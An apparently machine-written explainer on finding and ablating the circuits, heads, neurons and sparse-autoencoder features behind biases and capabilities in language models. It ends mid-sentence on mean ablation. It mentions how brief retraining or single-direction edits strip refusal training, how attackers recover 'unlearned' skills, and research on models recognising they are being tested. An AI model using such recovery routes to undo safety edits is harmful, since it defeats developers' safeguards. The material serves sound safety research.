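# Finding and disabling the circuits behind biases and capabilities in deployed AI models

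## What a circuit is and what switching one off means

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it learns behaviours that nobody programmed, some of them unwanted. It may score the same job application lower when the name at the top changes, or give competent help with a dangerous pathogen. Interpretability research tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Some researchers want to use that knowledge to switch off the parts behind an unwanted behaviour and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They call this debiasing when the target is a prejudice, and usually unlearning when the target is knowledge or a skill.

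The repair matters most in safety-critical uses, where an output can harm a person. In hiring, a screening model can keep a qualified applicant from getting an interview. In clinical decisions, a model that suggests diagnoses or ranks patients by urgency can lead to worse care for someone because of their sex or ethnicity. Hazardous knowledge is different because even correct output can lead to harm, as when a user follows accurate instructions for a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

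### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. "The nurse said that" makes four tokens, so the model starts with four lists. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this running list, called the residual stream, to an information highway. Every layer reads from it and adds to it without replacing it.

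Each layer has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, then copies a transformed version of that token's information into the current token's stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's list by a grid of numbers to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second grid to return it to the size of the stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

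After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the contents of the residual stream after the last layer $L$ as a sum:

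$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list the token started with, and every other term is what one layer's heads or MLP added. Researchers can hope to remove a single part because a head's direct contribution is one term in the sum. But later heads and MLPs take the earlier terms as input, so deleting one term also changes what they compute.

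A model's weights are the numbers in the grids, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. An engineer can switch a part off by overwriting its activations each time the model runs, or by changing the weights once.

### One head, one pronoun

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and 3.1% to "he". It makes this prediction at the last token, "that", which has nothing to do with nursing. Attention heads must have carried the association there from "nurse", because only they move information between positions. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to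 GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, and suspect that a group of heads in its later layers carries the association.

Imagine that a single head carries most of the information from "nurse" to "that", where it writes something into the stream that raises the score of "she" and lowers the score of "he". The gap between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(22.4/3.1), or about 2.0. Suppose the head supplies 1.5 of those 2.0 points (an invented figure). If we set its output to zero and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks to 0.5, and the odds on "she" over "he" fall from about seven to one to less than two to one. The model still favours "she" because other parts supply the remaining half point.

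Switching off a component, or ablating it, means replacing its contribution with zero, its average over many inputs, or some other neutral value. A component is any part of the network that someone can single out and alter, such as an attention head, a neuron or a set of weights.

A head rarely produces a behaviour alone. The imagined head would need an earlier component to mark "nurse" as female-associated, and perhaps a later one to turn that mark into a pronoun. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a real circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses a pronoun to match a person's name. A head and the MLP in the first layer process the name, two heads in later layers fetch the result from the name's position, and two heads in still later layers write the matching pronoun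 into the output.

Some components have no physical boundary. The stream in GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers per token, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space: push the point one way along it and "she" becomes likelier, push it the other way and "he" does. If $\phi$ is such a direction with length one, then $\phi \cdot h$ measures how far along it the activation $h$ lies, and the subtraction

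$$h' = h - (\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$$

removes that position and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. A feature is a direction with an apparent meaning, usually one that a second network called a sparse autoencoder has picked out. Researchers moved to directions and features because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so that switching off a neuron for one reason disturbs the others. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

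Switching off a circuit usually leaves some of the behaviour in place. The survey calls a circuit necessary if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from an altered input. A circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and Barez and colleagues estimate that one typically explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour's variation. Later parts of a network can also make up for a part that has been switched off, which the literature calls the hydra effect.

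*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on real heads that had the opposite result to the nurse example. The researchers tested translation models with 7 and 9 billion parameters (weights) on sentences such as one about a housekeeper whom a later "she" identifies as a woman. Italian needs a masculine or feminine article for "housekeeper", so the model has to use the pronoun's gender to choose the article. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they drew on the pronoun during that choice and zeroed the top few. In one model, zeroing 4 of 1,024 heads turned 74% of the correct feminine articles into masculine ones. Across three models and three languages, zeroing 4 to 17 heads flipped 19 to 79% of the correct feminine articles, but fewer than 10% of the masculine ones. Zeroing up to 20 heads at random changed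 little.

Those heads carry evidence about gender from the sentence, and this evidence overrides a masculine default elsewhere in the model. An engineer who searched for "gender heads" and switched them off to make the translator fairer would have made it worse.

### What the 2020 study found and left open

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) had already shown a head in GPT-2 small that linked "She" to the nurse and "He" to the doctor in otherwise identical sentences. Such a visualization shows which words a head attends to, but not whether the model's output depends on that head. Vig and colleagues tested this with causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. It can, for example, separate a drug's direct effect on a patient from an indirect one, such as the effect of the aspirin the patient takes for a side effect.

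In the network, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin. To measure a neuron's role, researchers run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's activation at "man". They then run it on "The nurse said that", replacing the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value and leaving the input unchanged. The resulting shift in the odds of "he" against "she" is the part of the effect that flows through that neuron.

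Most of the effect came from a few components. In GPT-2 small, overwriting about 4% of neurons reproduced the effect of overwriting all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The test of attention heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six were in layers 4 and 5. A copy of the network with random, untrained weights showed no such pattern.

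All of these interventions swapped activations to take measurements, not to produce a less biased model. The team proposed that later work could use the analysis to decide where and how to intervene. This left open whether the parts that carry a bias are the right ones to switch off, and what else would stop working without them.

Even the location depended on the test. Chintam and colleagues searched the same small model using sentences of the "nurse said that" type and found the important heads mostly in the final layers. They attributed the difference to the choice of sentences. This suggests that a circuit found for gender bias is specific to the data set used to elicit the bias.

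### Bias and capability as measurements

An engineer who wants to remove a bias or capability from a model needs a number that should go down. For a bias, it is how much the output changes when only a demographic detail of the input changes, such as the name on a CV or the sex of a patient with given symptoms.

Pronoun experiments use a similar measure. Vig and colleagues divide the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse, this gives 3.1/22.4, or 0.14, where 1 would mean no preference. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio of "he" to "she" to 13.1, over ninety times as large. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, measure prejudice about nationality. They have a model complete phrases like "Afghan people are so", add up the probability it gives to positive words, and subtract the probability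 it gives to negative ones.

Another approach compares a whole set of answers with a reference distribution. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) had models attach a gender, a race or a level of education to each of 41 professions. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers match the reference and grows as they differ from it. What counts as bias depends on the reference. If a model labels 80 of 100 nurses female, its divergence is about 0.19 from an even split but zero from a workforce that is 80% female. Shan and Mueller used an even split for gender and race and US labour statistics for education.

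Their set-up also includes a safeguard that any debiasing project needs. Besides testing professions, they asked the models which gender or race a name suggests. That association is real, so the edit should not reduce the models' accuracy on this task. The need is greater for a clinical model, which must use a patient's sex when judging whether she might be pregnant but ignore it when it has no bearing on the answer. An edit that made the model ignore sex altogether would score well on a crude bias test but make the model unsafe to use with patients.

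A capability is a score on a set of tasks, and the form of the task matters. Recognising a fact among several options, stating it unprompted and carrying out a skill that uses it are different tasks, and a model may manage one but not another. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse certain geography questions. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as the one asking for the capital of Canada. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers and put each candidate to the edited models as a yes-or-no question. When the right answer was on the list, the edited models picked it 91% of the time, against 96% for the untouched original, which shows that the facts were still in the network. An attacker would have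 gained little in this instance, because the small model's own most frequent guess did just as well over all 159 questions.

Skills need their own tests. To measure a model's skill in the programming language Perl, Proud and Fram ran the programs it wrote and counted how many passed a set of checks, because an edited model can still produce plausible-looking code that doesn't work.

### When an edit is good enough

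Proud and Fram combine these measurements into a condition that an edit must meet. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. Then:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

The expression on the left is the damage to abilities the model was supposed to keep, which must stay under a bound ε. The expression on the right is performance on the target, $M$, which must stay under a threshold τ. $f$ ranges over question formats, and $a$ ranges over the attempts an attacker with a given budget could make to restore the ability, including no attempt. "Cast" means rounding the weights to the precision at which people will run the model.

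Some invented numbers show how the parts interact. Suppose a developer wants to remove a hazardous skill and sets ε at 0.05 and τ at 0.30. The threshold cannot go below 0.25, because one format is a four-way multiple choice and guessing alone scores that much. After the edit, the average score on retained tasks has dropped from 0.74 to 0.71, a loss of 0.03, so the left-hand condition holds. The target scores look like this:

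| Format | Edited model | Edited model after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the answer among four | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| State the answer | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Carry out the procedure | 0.02 | 0.41 |

The average of the six scores is 0.20, well under the threshold, but the edit still fails. The condition applies to the highest score because an attacker will choose the route that works. The developer makes a stronger edit that lowers the highest score to 0.28, but the loss on retained tasks rises to 0.12, which violates the other half of the condition.

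A third version might pass both and still fail once it ships. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and serve the model in a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Proud and Fram calculate that rounding to that format cancels any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight being changed. Rounding can therefore partly undo an edit that makes small changes to many weights, even if the edit passed testing before deployment.

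In their own code-removal experiments, the two researchers required that the share of working programs fall by less than 0.10 in two neighbouring languages, Python and Bash, and that prediction error on ordinary text rise only slightly. None of the methods they tried on models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters met all the requirements. The targets were harmless stand-ins, so the result does not carry over directly to hazardous biology or to the largest systems. The aim is to make recovery require a lot of computing power. The condition does not require permanent removal, because somebody with enough computing power can always train a new model.

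The condition comes from work on dangerous capabilities, but it also applies to bias. Suppose a screening model invites 62% of applicants when given male names and 54% of the same applicants when given female names, and τ is 2 percentage points. An edit that cuts the gap from 8 points to 1 appears to succeed, but it has failed in a different format if the gap is still 6 points when the CV mentions a women's football club instead of a female name. Recovery may also be unintentional, since an employer may restore the bias by retraining the model on its own past hiring decisions.

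### Why edit the model at all

With less work, a developer can instruct the model to ignore gender or decline certain topics, or filter its inputs and outputs. Instructions leave the underlying components in place, and how well they work can vary with the wording of the request. Filters suit cases where the harmful text is recognisable, but they do little about a biased score, because an applicant's 6 out of 10 looks the same whether or not it should have been a 7. Instructions and filters are also separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads a published model can run it without them. Training the model to refuse does change the weights, but Proud and Fram point out that a short retraining run or an edit along a single direction can remove the refusals, because the training leaves the underlying capability in place.

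Retraining the model on cleaner data would get closer to the cause, but it is very expensive, and a developer would have to repeat it each time an evaluation turned up a new problem. Lighter retraining of an existing model has side effects. When Chintam and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2 small on text with balanced pronouns, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 44%. Retraining only the ten heads they had linked to gender bias raised it by about 17%. Retraining ten random heads raised it by the same amount, so the smaller increase came from changing less of the model. However, retraining the ten linked heads improved the result on one of the bias tests, while retraining the random heads did not.

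Unlike the alternatives, editing requires access to the model's weights. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can write instructions and filter outputs, but it cannot switch off a head and has to rely on whatever the provider has done. Outside researchers also lack the weights of such models, so most of the published evidence comes from open models of up to a few tens of billions of parameters, and much of it from GPT-2.

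## Locating the components behind a bias or a capability

The most direct way to find the components behind a behaviour is to switch them off one at a time, by setting each to zero, and measure the model's output. Activation patching is a variant in which researchers instead give the component the value it takes on an altered input, as Vig and colleagues did in GPT-2.

According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the number of model runs a scan needs is the number of examples times the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so scanning them with 1,000 sentences takes 144,000 runs, which is feasible. Scanning its 36,864 neurons with the same sentences would take almost 37 million.

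In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) scanned the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to find those behind its skill at GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Zeroing the five heads that mattered most in a single scan lowered accuracy by 48 percentage points. A single scan can miss a head that matters only once another is gone. In a slower search, they removed the most important head, rescanned the rest, and repeated this until they had five. This lowered accuracy by 55 points but took 5,120 evaluations instead of 1,024.

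### Estimating all the effects at once

To avoid millions of runs, researchers estimate the effects with gradients. Write $f$ for a component's activation and $y$ for the output of interest, say the word "she". The component's indirect effect is the change in the log-probability of $y$ when someone sets the component to zero:

$$\text{IE} = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f \text{ set to } 0)$$

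A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. The software that trains neural networks can compute the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives an estimate for every component together:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = f \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial f}$$

This method is called attribution. For activation patching, the difference between the component's values on the two inputs replaces $f$. Each pair of inputs then needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components, so 1,000 pairs take about 3,000 passes.

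The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the current activation down to zero, which can make it badly wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature has an activation $f$ of 3 on "The nurse said that", the model chooses only between "she" and "he", and the score for "she" minus the score for "he" is $2f - 1$. With the feature on, this gap is 5 and "she" has a probability of 99.3%. With the feature off, the gap is −1 and the probability is 26.9%. The true effect on the log probability is ln 0.993 − ln 0.269, or 1.31. But the slope at $f = 3$ is only 0.013, because the probability of "she" is already so high that a slightly stronger feature can hardly raise it. The estimate is therefore 3 × 0.013, or 0.04, and an engineer who ranked components this way would miss a main cause of the bias.

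Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between zero and the actual activation:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{IG}} = f \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial f}\right|_{\,kf/N}$$

In the example, with $N = 10$, the slopes run from 1.46 at zero to 0.02 at 2.7. Their average is 0.51, which gives an estimate of 1.53. This is somewhat too high because each slope is measured at the steeper end of its step. Using more steps brings the estimate closer to 1.31.

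The plain estimate's accuracy on real networks depends on the component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy found that the estimates correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice the true size. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most of the features they studied but too low in the earliest layers, so they switched to integrated gradients with ten steps.

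Researchers often score edges instead of whole components. An edge carries one component's output into another's input, so an edge score can show that a head matters because of what it passes to one particular MLP. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, which described the pronoun circuit in GPT-2 small, tested edges individually. Edge attribution instead multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), exact patching needs one forward pass per edge, while edge attribution needs a small constant number of passes. Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to edge attribution in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Their version moves the whole input in steps from the altered sentence to the original, so a search with n steps takes n times as long.

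Researchers can use attribution to shortlist components, then switch those components off to check their actual effects. This catches overestimates, but a component whose effect the estimate missed never reaches the shortlist. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes Guided-AP, a method that partly addresses this problem by measuring a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

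### Components that respond and components that drive

Attribution combines how active a component is with how strongly the output depends on it. Some simpler methods use only the activations, not the model's output. To rank components by correlation, researchers run the model on labelled texts and compute how closely each component's activation follows the label. To get a difference of means, they average the activations over, for example, texts about women and subtract the average over texts about men, which gives a direction.

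Two invented features show how correlation and attribution can rank components differently. Feature A has an activation of 5.0 on "nurse" and 0.2 on "engineer", and each unit of it raises the log-probability of "she" by 0.01. Feature B has activations of 1.2 and 0.9, and each unit raises the log-probability by 1.5. Correlation ranks A higher because A separates the two words almost perfectly. Attribution on the nurse sentence ranks B higher, with a score of 1.8 against 0.05 for A. Feature A may represent that a job is typically female without any later component using that information to choose a pronoun. Switching off B would change the pronouns, but switching off A would not.

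A could still matter on another task, for instance if the same model scores job applications and a later component uses A to do so. An attribution score holds only for the inputs and output used to compute it, so an engineer has to run the search on the task where the model will be used. Shan and Mueller tried both rankings in their study of professions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a real example of the difference between what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John.

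Both kinds of search can pick out components by chance. A ranking always has top entries, even when the network contains nothing to find. If someone tests 30,000 features for a link to gender and accepts a 1% false positive rate, about 300 will pass by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they used the standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons, they found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper points out that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Vig and colleagues ran their analysis on such a network and found no pattern, which makes their result on GPT-2 more convincing.

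### Splitting activations into features

Attribution works for attention heads, neurons and directions, so researchers have to choose what to score. Marks and colleagues chose the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a person inspecting a head or neuron with several roles cannot tell whether to disable it.

An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations that they have recorded from a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum:

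$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. Training minimises

$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The squared error penalizes an inaccurate copy and the sum penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters and 512 numbers per token in its residual stream. Each SAE had 32,768 features, which is 64 times 512.

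The reconstruction always loses something. In their SAEs, the error term held between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations. Even a small loss can make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the activations at one layer were replaced with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at many layers, which could make the loss worse.

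Marks and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping $\varepsilon$ as a separate component. Unless someone removes a feature, the model computes exactly what it did before, and switching off feature $i$ subtracts only $f_i v_i$. However, part of a bias may be in $\varepsilon$, where no one can interpret it.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* argues for using features rather than neurons, based on a grammar task in which the model has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because a single error term can carry as much information as many neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

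### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The same researchers then used features to repair a biased classifier. In their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person decides which features to remove. The classifier's task was to tell professors from nurses using data from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender.

The training data included only male professors and female nurses, to make it as misleading as possible. A classifier could get every training example right using gender alone, and the labels would not reveal that it had learned the wrong thing. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

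The researchers trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, then used attribution to find the 67 features that drove its decisions. For each feature, a person looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed when it was turned off. The person judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the occupation, including one that promotes female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set those 55 to zero, and in a further version also retrained the classifier on the same misleading data.

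| Classifier | Occupation correct (%) | Prediction matches gender (%) | Worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

In the gender column, 50% means that gender no longer helps to predict the classifier's answer. Removing the features brought the figure most of the way to 50%, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The method worked without any biographies of male nurses or female professors in the training set. An employer may similarly lack balanced data if almost everyone it has hired for a job was of one sex.

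The neuron row shows much worse results, even though the researchers had the advantage of using the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove. They had first tried having a person choose the neurons, but gave up because almost none of them made sense. The experiment used a very small model and a classifier that only had to choose between two occupations. In a recruitment model that writes free-text assessments, a bias can affect the output in many more ways.

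### Bias edges in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Chandna and colleagues ran edge attribution on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 to see whether biases about nationality and gender have a stable location. They compared phrases like "Afghan people are so" with the same phrases about Emirati people, for whom they had observed no bias. For gender, they replaced professions such as "doctor" with "broadcaster", the profession that produced the most neutral predictions.

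The highest-scoring edges clustered in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, mainly in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large, and in layers 0 to 11, 30 and 31 of Llama 2, which are nearly half of that model's layers. To lower the bias measure by 90%, the researchers had to disable about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. They conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but these figures show that it is more spread out.

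The location of a bias also depended on wording. Putting "As expected," in front of the nationality phrase left little overlap between the old and new sets of top edges. The gender edges were steadier, overlapping substantially between a sentence about a doctor's mistake and one about a doctor's miracle. Nationality and gender bias shared almost no edges, so finding one hardly helped with finding the other. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of texts, also changed the important edges, even when the texts were by Shakespeare and the amount of bias stayed the same. A hospital that fine-tunes a repaired model on its own notes therefore cannot assume that the bias still depends on the same edges.

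Finally, the researchers overwrote the top 400, 1,000 and 3,000 edges in the three models with values from an altered sentence. They measured the bias again, along with two unrelated skills: judging whether a sentence is grammatical and recognising names of people, places and organisations.

| Model | Bias tested | Change in bias | Grammar judgement | Name recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | nationality | −36% | −23% | −20% |
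| GPT-2 Small | gender | −22% | −1% | −3% |
| GPT-2 Large | nationality | +9% | −3% | −6% |
| GPT-2 Large | gender | −3% | −6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | nationality | −9% | −2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | gender | −29% | −6% | −6% |

These results are for one wording of each test. When "As expected," was added to the start of the prompt, the edit to GPT-2 Large lowered the nationality bias by 71% instead of raising it by 9%, so a single wording can't reliably show how well such an edit works. In GPT-2 Small, the edges behind the nationality bias are evidently used for many other tasks too, while the edges behind the gender bias could be removed with little harm to the model's other abilities.

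### Heads behind a capability

Attribution needs an output measure that changes smoothly, such as a log-probability. Maths skill is measured by counting how many long worked answers end in the right number, and that count has no useful gradient. Bair and colleagues therefore went back to switching heads off, but in groups. They borrowed the idea from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

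Each of their evaluations switches off a random group of heads and records the accuracy. If accuracy tends to fall whenever a certain head is in the group, whichever other heads are in it, that head is probably important. A regression works this out for all heads together:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ holds the accuracies from $M$ evaluations, $\Phi$ records which heads were switched off in each, $\beta_0$ is the model's normal accuracy, and $x$ holds the unknown effect of each head. The last term pushes most effects to zero. If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter, the number of evaluations needed grows roughly with $k \log(N/k)$ instead of $N$. The method assumes that the effect of switching off several heads together is approximately the sum of their individual effects.

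On GSM8K, a search using 100 evaluations found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48 points, the same drop as with the single scan, which used 1,024 evaluations. Averaged over repeated searches, the drop was 41 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 60 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while scores on general language benchmarks fell by about one point. Removing five heads lowered swearing in the Llama model by 80 points and success at writing code by 12. Removing heads found with GSM8K also lowered performance on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, which suggests that they contribute to the skill and not just to results on one data set. Two of these heads, which earlier work on the same model had linked to the first and second number in a sum, accounted for most of the effect.

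Repeated searches returned different lists of heads. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average a third of the top five heads from the one-by-one scan, and with 300 it recovered about half. The researchers attributed this to the other heads mattering too little to rank reliably. The model also performed poorly when they kept the task-specific heads but removed most others, so these heads, though necessary for the skill, are far from sufficient.

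Some heads were necessary for nearly every task. Zeroing one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model began to repeat itself. Anyone who measured only the maths score would have mistaken it for a head specialised in maths. Bair and colleagues filtered out these universal heads before reporting their results.

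The method found much less for the hazardous capabilities that developers most want to remove. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers saw only weak signs that particular heads supported this knowledge, and no search method produced a large drop in the score. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered the WMDP score to 25%, which is chance, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format, to chance. The head apparently helps the model answer multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge, so a developer who checked only the WMDP score would wrongly conclude that removing the head had removed the hazardous knowledge.

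### Neurons or features

Since October 2026, researchers have again been arguing about whether they need sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The original case for SAEs rested on superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Early attempts to interpret individual neurons seemed to support this idea. A 2023 OpenAI project could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

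Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field, himself included, misread this evidence. He thinks most of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that start with one concept and extend to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes. He objects to SAEs because researchers who use them study a substitute for the network.

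Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This 35-billion-parameter model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. At each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

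inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token to stay within the same 2.9%, but a larger number: about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. This does not contradict the claim that each neuron is readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It does mean that a person who wants to inspect every neuron that contributes to a decision has more to read in a larger model. The strongest neurons also change from token to token, so an engineer could not permanently delete the other 92%.

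Shone and Dunlap, of the AI company Anthropic, reached a more limited conclusion. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person can understand how the model recalls it even though no single neuron stores it. This makes it difficult to remove one fact without affecting others, because each of the neurons probably helps with other facts too. For example, switching off the "John" neuron to impair answers about password cracking would also weaken answers about the Gospels.

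The older and newer results may both be right about the models they cover. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons in Pythia-70M, but Goodfire's language-model results come from models hundreds of times larger. The search method also matters. According to inneratom-ai, the research lab Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model's behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of Goodfire's findings to carry over to closed models but notes that outsiders cannot check this.

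Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from this kind of question in late 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up the ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on concrete safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tests that stand in for the real goal. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or adding a direction to the activations, and designing something more complex only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering along a direction worked better than complex methods.

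For a biased screening model, the proxy task is to close the gap between applicants who differ only in gender while preserving the model's other abilities. Researchers can directly compare neuron edits and SAE feature edits on this task, and both should have to outperform a prompt instruction to ignore gender.

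## Choosing how to disable what was found

Once a search has found a set of heads, neurons or features, or a single direction, the engineer has to decide what to replace it with and where to make the edit. A run-time edit overwrites activations on every run without changing the weights, so the engineer can adjust or remove it at any time. But it protects only people who use that copy of the model, so a developer who publishes a model needs to make the edit in the weights.

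### Overwriting a component

Zero ablation is the simplest run-time edit. If $a$ is a neuron's activation or a head's output, the engineer sets

$$a' = 0$$

on every input. This needs no further data and adds almost nothing to the running cost. The drawback is that zero may be an unusual value for the component. Some heads add roughly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text, and later layers depend on that constant. Zeroing such a head removes the constant along with the information that varies between inputs.

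Mean ablation keeps the constant. The engineer runs the model on $N$ texts, without labels, and replaces the component's value with its average:

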